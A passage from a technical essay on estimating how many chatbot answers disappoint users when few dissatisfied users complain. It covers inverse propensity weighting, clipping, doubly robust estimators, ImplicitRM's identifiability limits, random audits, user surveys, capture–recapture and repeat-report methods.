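If the developer thinks that users report 4% of bad medical answers when they really report 2%, each complaint gets a weight of 25. The estimated share of medical answers that are bad is then 15%, half the true figure. The medical answers still look worse than the coding answers, but they would look better with a guess above 6%. A guess of 1% would give an estimate of 60%, twice the true figure.

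Errors in *q* can be just as damaging. If the true *q* is 0.5%, as before, a developer who assumes it is 0.8% would estimate that 12.5% of medical answers are bad, even though the error is only three complaints per thousand satisfied users.

Joachims and colleagues also tested their method with wrong propensities. Overestimating the small ones did little harm, and the method still beat unweighted clicks. Underestimating them could be harmful, because a few clicks then received enormous weights. They note that using raw clicks amounts to assuming people look at every position equally often, which is a particularly poor guess. Likewise, a developer who ranks coding and medical answers by raw complaints assumes users report both equally readily. A rough estimate of the difference in readiness would be an improvement, as long as it isn't far too large.

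### Variance and clipping

Even with the right rates, an estimate that relies on a few heavily weighted complaints is unstable. In a sample of 1,000 medical answers, the developer should expect six complaints. Four or eight would be unsurprising, and would give estimates of 20% and 40%. In general, each answer contributes a variance of

$$\frac{b}{t} - b^2$$

compared with *b* − *b*² if every user gave an honest verdict. For the medical answers this makes the variance 71 times as large, so the developer needs 71 times as many answers for the same precision. For the coding answers, the figure is about five.

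The usual remedy is clipping, which sets a minimum τ for the propensity and uses max(*t*, τ) in its place. With τ at 5%, each medical complaint counts 20 times instead of 50. The estimate is steadier but settles at 12%, not 30%. Whether this helps depends on how much data there is:

| Medical answers in the sample | Typical error without clipping | Typical error with τ = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39 points | 24 points |
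| 1,000 | 12 points | 19 points |

The typical error is the root mean square, which combines bias and random variation. More data removes the random variation but not the bias, so some researchers lower τ as the sample grows.

Clipping is so common in search that Oosterhuis (2022), in *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, is surprised that researchers emphasize unbiased estimators so much when they use biased versions in their experiments. Search engines can clip without adding much bias. On the live engine that Joachims and colleagues tested, the lowest examination probability was 0.12, so no click had a weight much above eight, and a minimum of 10% would have changed none of the weights. But with the same minimum, the medical answers would appear bad 6% of the time, and the coding answers would again look worse.

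### Doubly robust estimation

Another way to steady the estimate is to start from a prediction and use the complaints only to correct it. Suppose a classifier trained on paid ratings predicts that an answer, or a group of similar answers, is bad with probability *p*. Translated from clicks to complaints, Oosterhuis's doubly robust estimator is

$$p + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{C_i - q - (t_i - q)\,p}{\max(\bar t - q,\ \tau)}$$

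where *N* users saw the answer, $t_i$ is the reporting rate for user *i*, and $\bar t$ is the average rate. The numerator compares what each user did with what the prediction implied. If there are more complaints than *p* would lead one to expect, the estimate rises above *p*.

In the medical example, suppose there are no false complaints and τ is 5%. If the classifier predicts 25%, the developer should see complaints about 0.5% of the answers but sees 0.6%. Dividing the 0.1-point difference by 5% adds 2 points, for an estimate of 27%. A poor prediction of 10% leads to an estimate of 18%. Both are closer to the true 30% than the 12% from clipping alone.

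Statisticians had used doubly robust estimators long before, but they knew which cases had labels in those applications. A click log doesn't show whether the user looked at a result and rejected it or never saw it, and silence after a chatbot's answer is ambiguous in the same way. Oosterhuis's estimator instead uses the average chance that a user looks at each position. In simulations with five results per page, it needed fewer than a million logged searches to match what inverse propensity weighting achieved with a billion.

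A chatbot developer should expect much less, partly because a good prediction can't make up for a wrong reporting rate here, despite the name "doubly robust". If the classifier correctly predicts 30% but the developer wrongly believes *t* is 4%, there seem to be too few complaints, and the formula lowers the estimate to 18%. Oosterhuis's guarantees for search also require correct figures for how position affects clicks.

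The other reason is that if everyone who sees an answer has the same reporting rate and there is no clipping, *p* cancels out and leaves (*C* − *q*)/(*t* − *q*) averaged over users. The same happens when only one person sees the answer, which is normal for a chatbot that writes a new response each time. The prediction then helps only by reducing the bias from clipping.

### Attention to a position and the urge to complain

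The swap experiment works because a search engine can move a document without changing it. Complaints have no equivalent experiment, because the answer itself affects whether a disappointed user complains. Replacing a warm answer with a curt one changes both how many people are disappointed and how readily they report it. A developer can randomise things around the answer, such as whether the product asks for feedback, but can't randomise how awkward people feel about criticising an apology.

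In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis establishes how much this matters. The proof covers any method that converts each click or non-click into a number, using only information about how the result appeared, and then averages the numbers. Nearly all weighting methods in the field fit this description. Without control over how the search engine orders its results, such a method can guarantee unbiased estimates only if the click probability is a straight-line function of relevance:

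$$P(\text{click}) = \alpha R + \beta$$

Here β is the click rate for an irrelevant result, not the drift penalty. Both α and β may depend on the circumstances in which a result is displayed, but not on its relevance. If users compare everything on the page and choose each result in proportion to its relevance, for example, the relationship between click rate and relevance is a curve, and no such method can correct for it.

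The complaint equation is linear in *b*, with slope *t* − *q* and intercept *q*, so it passes the first part of the test. Whether it passes the second part depends on what makes *t* vary. Tone causes little trouble, because a developer can recognise a warm answer without knowing whether it is any good. With the rates from the first section, the formula turns the curt and warm answers' complaint rates of 6.8% and 2.6% back into the correct values of *b*, 20% and 40%. Differences in how noticeable errors are cause more trouble, because a developer can't tell that an answer contains an error few people will spot without already knowing that the answer is wrong.

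This problem is partly avoidable. Joachims and colleagues observe that the method needs propensities only for results that drew clicks, so the weights can depend on information from the clicks. Similarly, a developer can examine an answer after someone complains about it and choose the weight according to the fault.

Suppose 10,000 coding answers include 400 that crash and 600 that silently return a wrong result. Users report half of the crashes and 2% of the wrong results, so the log contains 200 complaints about crashes and 12 about wrong results. Weighting each complaint by the inverse of its reporting rate, 2 for crashes and 50 for wrong results, recovers the true counts of 400 and 600.

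Suppose an update halves the crashes and doubles the wrong results, so that the share of bad answers rises from 10% to 14%. Weighting complaints by fault gives the right figure, but a developer who applies the old average reporting rate of 21% to every complaint will conclude that the share has fallen to about 6%. Sorting complaints by fault therefore seems well worth the effort. But the developer still has to find out the reporting rate for each fault, and weighting can't account for faults that nobody reports.

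### One answer instead of a list

A search page also provides comparisons that a chatbot doesn't. If a user skips two results and clicks on the third, all three judgments come from the same person with the same question, much as when a paid rater compares two answers. A chatbot usually shows one answer, so a user's general harshness or leniency doesn't cancel out as it would in a comparison.

*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2025) argues that even in search, existing corrections treat all clicks as if they came from an "average" user. This assumption is riskier for complaints. In the earlier example, where 5% of users report every bad answer and the rest report none, weighting each complaint by 20 gives the right total if both groups get bad answers equally often. But if the users who never complain mostly ask medical questions and the others mostly ask about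 code, the weighted complaints will mainly cover coding answers and miss almost all the bad medical ones.

### Results from Baidu's logs

Most evidence for these methods comes from simulated users who behave as the method assumes. The Chinese search company Baidu made a harder test possible by releasing logs of 1.2 billion search sessions, along with experts' relevance ratings for a separate set of queries. In tests published with the data, four standard corrections did no better overall than ignoring position bias.

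In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) repeated those experiments with cleaner data and more careful tuning, because they suspected that flaws in the originals might explain the result. They trained small rankers on about 1.8 million sessions, and trained larger language models from scratch on a bigger sample. The table shows how well the rankings agreed with the experts' ratings, using a score that gives most credit for good results near the top. "One at a time" means the ranker learned from each result separately, and "whole page" means it learned by comparing the results shown together.

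| Ranker | Raw clicks | Inverse propensity weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Small, one at a time | 7.55 | 7.44 |
| Small, whole page | 7.84 | 7.89 |
| Language model, one at a time | 7.25 | 6.30 |
| Language model, whole page | 8.48 | 7.45 |

Weighting made a slight difference to the small rankers and made the language models considerably worse. Comparing results across the page helped much more, but a chatbot that shows one answer can't use that method. BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, scored 9.54, compared with 6.69 for a random order. It beat every ranker trained on clicks, including some small rankers that had BM25's score as an input.

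Position bias was strong by all four methods of estimating it, so a lack of bias wasn't the problem. Correcting for it improved predictions of users' clicks but didn't improve results on the experts' ratings. Judging a complaint model by how well it predicts complaints may therefore be misleading.

Hager and colleagues consider several explanations. The rankers learned from the ten results users saw, while the experts also rated documents from much further down. Users' behaviour may be more complicated than the examination model allows. The experts may also have disagreed with users about what was relevant. The corrections are meant to recover users' opinions, so expert ratings would then be a partly unfair test of them. Weighting passed the live test by Joachims and colleagues, which measured success by clicks. Hager and colleagues stress that their findings apply only to this dataset.

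*Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (Yu, Bi and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific explanation. In Baidu sessions with any clicks, about two-thirds had one click and 1.2% had more than two. People often stop once they have what they need, so they leave good results unclicked even after looking at them. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second weight for how likely a results page was to get any click. On their version of the expert test, where 1 is a perfect score, raw clicks scored 0.495, position weighting 0.493 and the combined weights 0.502. As in the earlier study, position weighting alone did not help. Raw clicks beat BM25 (0.477) this time, so BM25's large lead in the earlier study may be partly due to the choice of data and inputs.

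The worst score in this comparison, 0.409, came from a method that treats an unclicked result near the top as probably irrelevant because the user must have seen it. But the search engine had put those results near the top because they were good. The method misinterprets silence, as did the learner that treated every unpunished mistake as approved.

Many companies predict clicks by adding the outputs of two networks, one that estimates relevance and one that estimates the effect of position. Earlier studies found that rankers trained this way were worse when the clicks came from a better search engine. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) shows that a good search engine does no harm if the model of user behaviour is exactly right, but can amplify even small errors in the model if they are related to where the engine places documents. A chatbot could have the same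 problem if its developer's estimates of *t* are least accurate for the style of answer that the current policy produces most often.

The same paper proves that the two networks can separate relevance from position only if the same document, or very similar ones, appears in different positions. Search logs often contain such cases by accident. A chatbot's log has no positions, so a developer who wants to estimate *t* and *b* together from complaints must find something else that changes one without changing the other.

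## Can a model tell response quality from readiness to report?

Using only the log, Wang and colleagues' method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to estimate whether users like a response and another to estimate whether they would act on it. It is the most direct attempt so far to separate response quality from readiness to give feedback, and it had the best overall fit on all three datasets in the main comparison with other methods. But the log only shows how often users both like a response and act on it, and many different pairs of estimates fit that equally well.

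### Four hidden groups

ImplicitRM learns from copies, and users copy a response only if they both like it and are ready to copy it. Someone who asks for the planets in order may well paste a correct list into a document, but someone who feels overwhelmed at work probably won't copy a breathing exercise, however much it helps.

Suppose the first network estimates that 80% of readers like a certain response (*y* = 0.8), and the second that 10% are ready to copy (*a* = 0.1). Out of 1,000 readers, the method then expects:

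| Likes the response | Ready to copy | Log shows | Readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A copy | 80 |
| No | Yes | Nothing | 20 |
| Yes | No | Nothing | 720 |
| No | No | Nothing | 180 |

A reader who copied certainly belongs in the first row. For the other 920, the method calculates the probability of each remaining group:

$$P(\text{dislikes, ready} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{(1-y)\,a}{1-ya} = \frac{0.02}{0.92} \approx 2\%$$

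$$P(\text{likes, not ready} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{y\,(1-a)}{1-ya} = \frac{0.72}{0.92} \approx 78\%$$

$$P(\text{dislikes, not ready} \mid \text{no copy}) = \frac{(1-y)(1-a)}{1-ya} = \frac{0.18}{0.92} \approx 20\%$$

These probabilities become training labels. Let *w* be the probability that this reader liked the response, and *v* the probability that they were ready to copy. The two losses are

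$$L_{\text{preference}} = -w\ln y - (1-w)\ln(1-y)$$

$$L_{\text{readiness}} = -v\ln a - (1-v)\ln(1-a)$$

For a reader who didn't copy, *w* is 0.78 and *v* is 0.02, so the losses are 0.52 and 0.15. For a reader who copied, *w* and *v* are both 1, and the losses are 0.22 and 2.30. The method holds the labels fixed while it adjusts both networks, then recalculates the labels from the new estimates and repeats both steps.

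In a version of the method for complaints, "is dissatisfied" replaces "likes the response" and "ready to complain" replaces "ready to copy". The first network then estimates the probability *b* that a response is bad, the second estimates the reporting rate *t*, and responses with a low *b* get a high reward. The 720 readers who liked the response but didn't copy it become 720 dissatisfied users who didn't complain. This version would also have to assume that satisfied users never complain (*q* = 0). Wang and colleagues leave accidental feedback, such as misclicks, to future work.

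### Results on simulated copies

Real logs don't contain users' true opinions, so Wang and colleagues simulated copying on three public datasets of rated responses. HelpSteer has about 37,000 responses rated for helpfulness, UltraFeedback has responses to about 64,000 prompts graded by GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has over 30,000 dialogues labelled for harmfulness. The researchers divided each dataset into good and bad responses at the median rating and marked some of the good ones as copied. They trained both networks, which were small and built on the same frozen language model, on these marks and compared the preference estimates with the true labels.

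The table shows R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The last two rows show versions of ImplicitRM with one part disabled.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive: no copy means dislike | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Best of five propensity-based methods | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.709 |
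| Non-negative positive-unlabelled learning | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| Best positive-unlabelled or noisy-label method | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.754 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |
| ImplicitRM, assuming nobody silently likes a response | 0.244 | 0.446 | 0.685 |
| ImplicitRM, readiness network frozen | 0.219 | 0.395 | 0.646 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets, although several methods had a lower average absolute error on HelpSteer and two did on UltraFeedback. Its advantage was largest when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, it led the naive classifier by about 0.65 when users copied 10% of the good responses, and by 0.10 when they copied 90%.

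The researchers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train two chatbots, and had another language model judge whether the chatbots' answers to harmful requests were safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, switching from the naive reward model to ImplicitRM raised the share of safe answers from 84% to 93% on HarmBench, from 90% to 97% on StrongReject and from 77% to 88% on WildGuardMix. The best competing reward models reached 91%, 94% and 84%. But the judge counted every refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused everything would have scored 100%.

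### The log determines only the product

Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss they would get if they knew every user's opinion. The proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, but the method calculates them from its own two estimates, so the guarantee holds only if those estimates are right.

Suppose that 80% of 1,000 readers like the response and 10% are ready to copy, so 8% copy it. If the networks have the right values, the method counts the 80 copiers and 720 silent readers as having liked the response, so the preference estimate stays at 0.8. Now suppose the networks have the values swapped, with 0.1 for preference and 0.8 for readiness. The method then counts the 80 copiers and only 20 silent readers as having liked the response, so the estimate stays at 0.1 and training does not correct it.

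Both pairs predict an 8% copying rate, as does any pair whose product is 0.08, so they all fit the log equally well. More data would make the 8% estimate more precise but wouldn't favour any of these pairs. Complaint logs have the same ambiguity, as in the spreadsheet example from the first section. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) calls separating the two factors from such data "clearly impossible in general".

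### What could have broken the tie

ImplicitRM's losses don't determine which network should learn preference. The two networks have the same design and receive the same input, and swapping their outputs leaves the total loss unchanged. If both start at 0.5, they receive identical updates. If the copying rate is 8% and each update moves an estimate all the way to its average label, both estimates go from 0.5 to 0.39 to 0.34 and eventually settle at 0.28, the square root of 0.08.

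Networks normally start with different random weights, which could lead the two to learn different things, but Wang and colleagues don't report how they set the starting weights. The underlying language model may also have helped, since the default, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, is itself a reward model. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes a collection of training data for reward models that includes all three test datasets. If FsfairX learned from similar data, it may already have seen some of the ratings. But both networks used its features, so this wouldn't explain why one learned preference and the other readiness. ImplicitRM also outperformed the naive classifier when built on ordinary language models. With Qwen3-8B on PKU-SafeRLHF, for instance, it scored 0.755, compared with 0.479 for the naive classifier.

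Tuning is another possible explanation. According to an earlier draft, *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Preference*, the researchers chose the learning rate and batch size using a held-out validation set. If that set contained the true labels, they would have favoured settings in which the preference network happened to learn preference. A developer with only a log couldn't tune the model this way, because the log doesn't contain true labels.

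A bigger problem is that ImplicitRM is meant for data in which readiness varies between responses, but the simulated data has no such variation that a log could reveal. In the simulation's first step, users act on every good response and half of the bad ones, but acting on a bad response leaves no record because nobody copies it. The researchers then adjust the number of copies at random until a chosen share of the good responses has one. Every good response therefore has the same chance of being copied, whether it is a list of planets or a breathing exercise.

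The constant-rate assumption behind standard positive-unlabelled learning holds in this simulation, so a violation of it can't explain why those methods scored lower, although Wang and colleagues suggest it does. A readiness network frozen at the wrong constant value would also do badly, so the frozen network's poor results don't establish their conclusion that readiness differs between responses.

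The other ablation assumes that everyone who didn't copy a response disliked it, which makes its preference loss identical to the naive classifier's. Yet it scored 0.685 against the classifier's 0.554 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 0.446 against 0.146 on UltraFeedback. On all three datasets, the ablation's gain over the classifier is larger than the full method's further gain over the ablation. Differences in tuning, or in when training stopped, may therefore account for more of the improvement than the treatment of silence does.

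### Scale or ranking?

R² depends on the scale of the estimates as well as their order. Suppose half of the responses are good, a classifier can recognise them perfectly, and users copy 10% of them. The naive classifier learns to score good responses 0.1 and bad ones 0. It ranks every good response above every bad one, but its R² is −0.62.

Suppose ImplicitRM's two networks learn identical values, each scoring good responses 0.32, the square root of 0.1, and bad ones 0. The ranking is the same as before, but R² rises by 0.68 to 0.06, even though neither network has separated preference from readiness. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap, about 0.65, on UltraFeedback at the same copying rate. The match may be partly luck, because real classifiers make mistakes and the same calculation predicts a gain of only 0.01 at a copying rate of 90%, where they found 0.10.

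A fairer baseline would divide the naive classifier's outputs by the copying rate, as Elkan and Noto's correction does. In this example, that would raise R² to 1. The paper doesn't include this comparison or any direct measure of ranking, such as how often a good response scores above a bad one. So we can't tell how much of the gain comes from correcting the scale, but it could be most of it.

The chatbots' safety scores are better evidence that the ranking improved. The researchers trained the chatbots with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that normally compares several responses to the same prompt and standardises the differences in reward. Multiplying every reward by the same number would therefore not affect training. ImplicitRM still led to safer answers than the naive classifier, so it may rank responses better when data is limited. But the unexplained ablation result is a reason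 for caution here too, because better tuning could also improve the ranking.

Changing the scale can't correct the ranking of the curt and warm answers from earlier sections. Not counting false complaints, the curt answer draws complaints 6% of the time and the warm one 2%, although they disappoint 20% and 40% of their readers. If the two networks learned identical values for each answer, the estimated disappointment rates would be 24% for the curt answer and 14% for the warm one. The reward model would still score the warm answer higher, even though it disappoints twice as many readers.

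### Restricting the shape of the two curves

A developer can rule out some competing explanations by assuming more about how quality and reporting behave. Furmańczyk and colleagues assume that each probability is a logistic function of a weighted sum of the case's features. They prove that the product then determines both functions, but not which one describes quality and which describes reporting. This excludes, for example, the explanation that everyone reports bad answers, because the complaint rate would then be a single logistic function, and the product of two logistic functions isn't logistic.

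One approach tells the quality function from the reporting function by assuming that the weights for quality are larger in total than those for reporting. This is risky for complaints. If tone strongly affects whether people complain, the weights for reporting could be larger, and the method would mistake readiness to complain for dissatisfaction. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data by Identifying the Annotation Process* (2020) avoids swapping the two functions by giving them different shapes, but the developer has to know which shape suits which function. Neither approach guarantees a correct split for networks flexible enough to fit almost any curve.

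In each training round, the algorithm in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023) picks the unlabelled cases most likely to be positive and uses them, with the labelled ones, to estimate the reporting rate. It then updates its estimate of quality. On 20 datasets, it did about as well as earlier methods or better. One of the paper's examples is close to the complaint problem, because users report some illegal content on social networks, but unreported content may be illegal too. However, the algorithm has to find the hidden positives before it can use them to estimate the reporting rate. If almost all complaints concern curt answers, it may miss the warm answers that disappointed users.

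Rejchel and colleagues also describe methods that use other assumptions. Some assume that the more likely a case is to be positive, the more readily people report it. For complaints, this means the answers most likely to disappoint also have the highest reporting rates. If so, raw complaint rates would already rank answers correctly, and the split would only fix the scale. The warm answer is a counterexample to this assumption. Other methods require the overall share of positives, which rules out many solutions but doesn't show which answers have the hidden complaints.

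### Features that affect only reporting

Recommender systems have a similar problem, because people can click on an item only if they have seen it. According to *Unbiased Implicit Recommendation and Propensity Estimation* (2020), Saito's methods from the same year use an item's popularity to estimate the chance that a user saw it, rather than learning that chance together with the user's interest in the item. The paper argues that popularity is too crude a measure and can still leave recommendations biased, so it proposes learning the two together. In Wang and colleagues' tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, the better of two methods from Saito's work had an R² of 0.639. Popularity is even less useful for complaints, since the number of people who have seen an answer is a poor guide to how readily they would criticise it.

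In the two-network search models that Hager and colleagues studied, the bias network takes only a document's position as input, so it can't model differences in quality between documents at the same position. They recommend using few features and simple networks when the search engine doesn't shuffle its results, because with many features, few documents in different positions are similar enough to compare. ImplicitRM has no comparable restriction, because both of its networks take the whole prompt and response as input.

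For complaints, the bias network could take only the page layout as input, such as the size of the thumbs-down button. If the reporting rate *t* depended only on layout, it would be the same for all answers shown with the same layout, and an answer with twice the complaint rate would disappoint twice as many readers. The developer could also show similar answers with different layouts to measure how much each layout changes *t*, and then compare answers across layouts.

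But this fails if *t* also depends on the answer. Suppose a larger button doubles everyone's readiness to complain. Complaints about the curt answer rise from 6% to 12%, and complaints about the warm one from 2% to 4%. The developer learns that the button affects complaints, but not that the warm answer has more dissatisfied readers who stay silent. Changing the layout separates its effect from the answer's, but the answer's effect still combines disappointment with reluctance to complain.

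Even when *t* depends only on the layout, the developer knows only the relative sizes of *b*, not the actual values. Knowing *b* or *t* in one case would be enough to fix the scale. If every dissatisfied user complained under some layout, the complaint rate there would equal *b*. If some answers, such as blank replies, disappointed everyone, their complaint rate under a given layout would equal *t* for that layout.

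When *t* also varies between answers, a reliable case helps only with answers that have the same reporting rate. For example, if users always report code that crashes, the complaint rate for crashes equals the rate at which crashes occur, but it doesn't show how many users notice a wrong total and say nothing. The developer needs evidence from outside the complaint log to estimate that number.

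## What extra data would show what silence means?

The most direct way to find out what silence means is to have experts judge a random sample of the responses that drew no complaint. A developer can also ask users, make complaining easier, or look for several reports of the same problem. Methods that rely more on random selection, which the developer controls, require fewer assumptions about users.

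### Auditing silent responses

In an earlier example, 10,000 responses drew 140 complaints, 100 of them from dissatisfied users, and 19.3% of the silent users were dissatisfied too. To estimate that last figure, auditors check *n* silent responses chosen at random. If they judge a share *p* to be bad, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If *p* is 19%, estimating it to within two percentage points takes about 1,500 audits, however many responses the product serves. At ten minutes each, the audits take 250 hours of expert time. If the auditors also check the 140 complaints, the developer can estimate that the reporting rate *t* is between about 4.5% and 5.5%.

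Each kind of answer needs its own sample, but a small sample is enough to detect a large difference. In the curt-and-warm example, 15% of the curt answer's silent readers were disappointed, compared with 39% of the warm answer's. Auditing a hundred silent readers of each answer would put the difference at about 24 points, give or take 12, which is enough to reverse the ranking based on complaints.

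Auditors often can't see what the user was trying to do. They would approve a good pasta recipe without knowing that the user is vegan, and might fault a formula for ignoring night shifts at a company that has none. So they can judge whether an answer is wrong more reliably than whether it disappointed the user. But they can also catch errors that no user noticed.

For example, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had reviewers read the medical records of a random sample of 770 Medicare patients for *Adverse Events in Hospitals*. A follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, checked whether the hospitals' own reporting systems had captured the harms the reviewers found. According to Advisory Board (2025), 49% of the 266 harms were missing and it was unclear whether another 16% had been captured, so the systems captured between 35% and 51%. For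 46% of the missing harms, staff hadn't considered the event to be harm.

### AI auditors

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) audited 100,000 WildChat conversations. Three language models tagged events in each conversation, such as a user expressing frustration, and Claude Opus 4.6 then used the tags to classify the conversation as failed or not. It classified 63% as failed, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. That share drops to 50% when single-exchange conversations are excluded, since a user who never writes again can't object in words.

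If the labels are right, between a fifth and a half of failures drew some visible objection. The evidence for the labels is that a second model, GPT-5.4, agreed with Claude in 94% of cases. But both models read the same tags, and agreement fell to 86% when they had only the conversations. The models could also make the same mistakes.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still "invisible". The drop is informative, but we can't learn much about reporting from the share of invisible failures, because no user saw the new answers.

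In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) had GPT-4.1 score 8,880 customer-support conversations from one to five, using software from Dimension Labs, where they work. Customers had rated only 537 of the conversations, but these allowed the model's scores to be compared with real ratings. The model's average score was 3.62 for the rated conversations and 2.91 for the rest, which suggests that silent customers were less satisfied.

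The model's scores correlated at 0.65 with the ratings customers had left in the chat. In 39 conversations it scored at least two points higher than the customer, and in 23 of these the assistant had been fluent and courteous without finishing the customer's task. An AI auditor with this weakness would overrate the warm answer, which is also the error that comes from relying on complaints. Nobody could check the scores for silent customers, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

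### Asking a random sample of users

The product could ask "Did this solve your problem?" after a random 1% of responses. If everyone answered honestly, the share saying no would estimate *b* without the developer needing to know *t* or *q*. Users also know what they were trying to do, which auditors have to guess.

Refusals can still bias the estimate of *b*, even when the developer chooses at random whom to ask, because satisfied and dissatisfied users may answer at different rates. Suppose 10,000 users get the question and 2,000 of them are dissatisfied. If 15% of dissatisfied users and 30% of satisfied users answer, the developer receives 300 noes and 2,400 yeses, and estimates *b* at 11% instead of 20%.

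If we assume nothing about the 7,300 who refused, *b* could be anywhere from 3% (if all of them were satisfied) to 76% (if none were). The width of that range always equals the refusal rate, so persuading 90% of a small sample to answer is better than collecting a huge number of ratings from only the people willing to give them. Paying people or following up would help, though both would cost more and interrupt people more.

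*Beyond Benchmarks (2026)*, a survey about chat assistants, shows how much people who complete a survey can differ from those who complete only part of it. Of those who completed it, 81.4% used an assistant daily, compared with 28.7% of those who completed only part. Average satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83 among those who completed the survey and 3.50 among those who didn't. The difference in satisfaction wasn't statistically significant, but only 20 of the partial respondents had rated ChatGPT, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference.

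People who do answer may also be too kind. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned users right after they talked with a chatbot. Many gave a perfect 5 when asked for a rating, but scores derived from what they said in the interview were more spread out, with a good number of 1s and 2s.

### Making complaints easier for some users

A developer could give a random half of users a larger thumbs-down button. Because the two groups receive equally good answers, *b* is the same in both. If the reporting rate goes from *t* to *t*′ and the false-complaint rate from *q* to *q*′, the complaint probability changes by

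$$\Delta m = b\,(t' - t) + (1-b)(q' - q)$$

Suppose complaints rise from 1.4% to 4.4% of responses and *q* doesn't change. Then *b* times the increase in *t* is three percentage points. That could mean *b* is 20% and *t* rose by 15 points, or *b* is 5% and *t* rose by 60. But *t* can't rise by more than 100 points, so at least 3% of responses are bad. This holds even if the developer doesn't know *q*, because an unchanged *q* cancels out.

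Whether the experiment can rank answers depends on how the button works. If it doubles everyone's readiness to complain, the curt answer still draws more of the extra complaints, as the previous section showed. But if it adds ten points to *t* for every answer, complaints rise by two points for the curt answer and four for the warm one, which is the correct order. An audit would still be necessary, because disappointing more people and making more people willing to speak up both raise the number of complaints, so the developer can't tell from the totals which answer is right.

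### Two complaint channels

Suppose that in one month 400 bad responses draw a thumbs-down, 300 draw a report through a separate form, and 60 draw both. The form caught 60 of the 400 that the button caught, or 15%. If it catches 15% of all bad responses, there must be 2,000, and 1,360 of them drew no complaint through either channel. In general, the estimate is

$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{n_{12}}$$

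where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the two counts and $n_{12}$ is the overlap. Ecologists call the method capture–recapture, because they use it to estimate animal populations from how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that a response's chance of appearing in one channel doesn't depend on whether it appears in the other. This is hard to believe for chatbots, because both reports usually come from the same person. Suppose there are 4,000 bad responses, and half go to people who never complain. The other half go to people who use the button 20% of the time and the form 15% of the time. The counts are again 400, 300 and 60, so the estimate is half the true number. The estimate can also be too high, if people who have used the form see no point in pressing the button.

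False complaints inflate the estimate. If 100 of the 300 form reports concern good responses and none of these is in the overlap, the right calculation is 400 × 200 / 60, or about 1,333. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes "ghost" animals, which cause the same problem for ecologists. An error in a genetic test adds an animal to the records that doesn't exist, so nobody can ever catch it again.

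Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, estimates how many AI agent actions are missing from several incomplete logs and shows how hard it is to notice when such an estimate fails. In simulations where losses were independent across logs, the 95% interval contained the true number about 95% of the time. When losses were a fifth more common among actions that one of the logs could not capture, the interval contained the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider.

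A random audit solves the independence problem because the second list can't depend on who likes to complain. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 responses are bad and 400 of those drew a thumbs-down. Auditors who check a random 1,500 responses should find about 300 bad ones, including about 60 with a thumbs-down. The arithmetic is then the same as before.

### Repeat reports of one incident

City governments have the same problem as chatbot developers. Few reports of fallen trees from a neighbourhood could mean that few trees fell or that residents seldom report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates the two using repeat reports of the same incident. The first report shows that the incident happened, and later reports show how readily people report it.

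They assume that once an incident occurs, independent reports arrive at a constant average rate λ until the city deals with it. The estimate of λ is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{reports after the first}}{\text{days of observation after the first report}}$$

If the city observes 100 fallen trees for ten days each and receives 50 further reports, λ is 0.05 a day. The average wait for a first report is 1/λ, or 20 days. An incident that lasts ten days has a 61% chance ($e^{-0.5}$) of never being reported.

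The count has to exclude the first report, because every incident in the data has one and including it would make residents look readier to report than they are. When the observation period ends also matters, because researchers who always stopped just before the second report would count zero reports whatever the true rate. Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is valid if the stopping time depends on the reporting rate λ only through the reports already received. They ended each observation period at the city's first inspection or work on the incident, or after 100 days if that came sooner.

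Their main dataset had 223,416 requests about New York street trees from 2017 to 2020. They removed repeat reports by the same caller where they could, which left 81,638 incidents after other cleaning. A regression then estimated how λ varied with the type of problem, the tree's condition and the location. It also allowed for incidents that would only ever draw one report, such as a personal request for pruning. These are some of the estimated average delays before a first report:

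| Incident | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage, tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or sidewalk problem, tree in fair condition | 111.3 days | 221.2 days |

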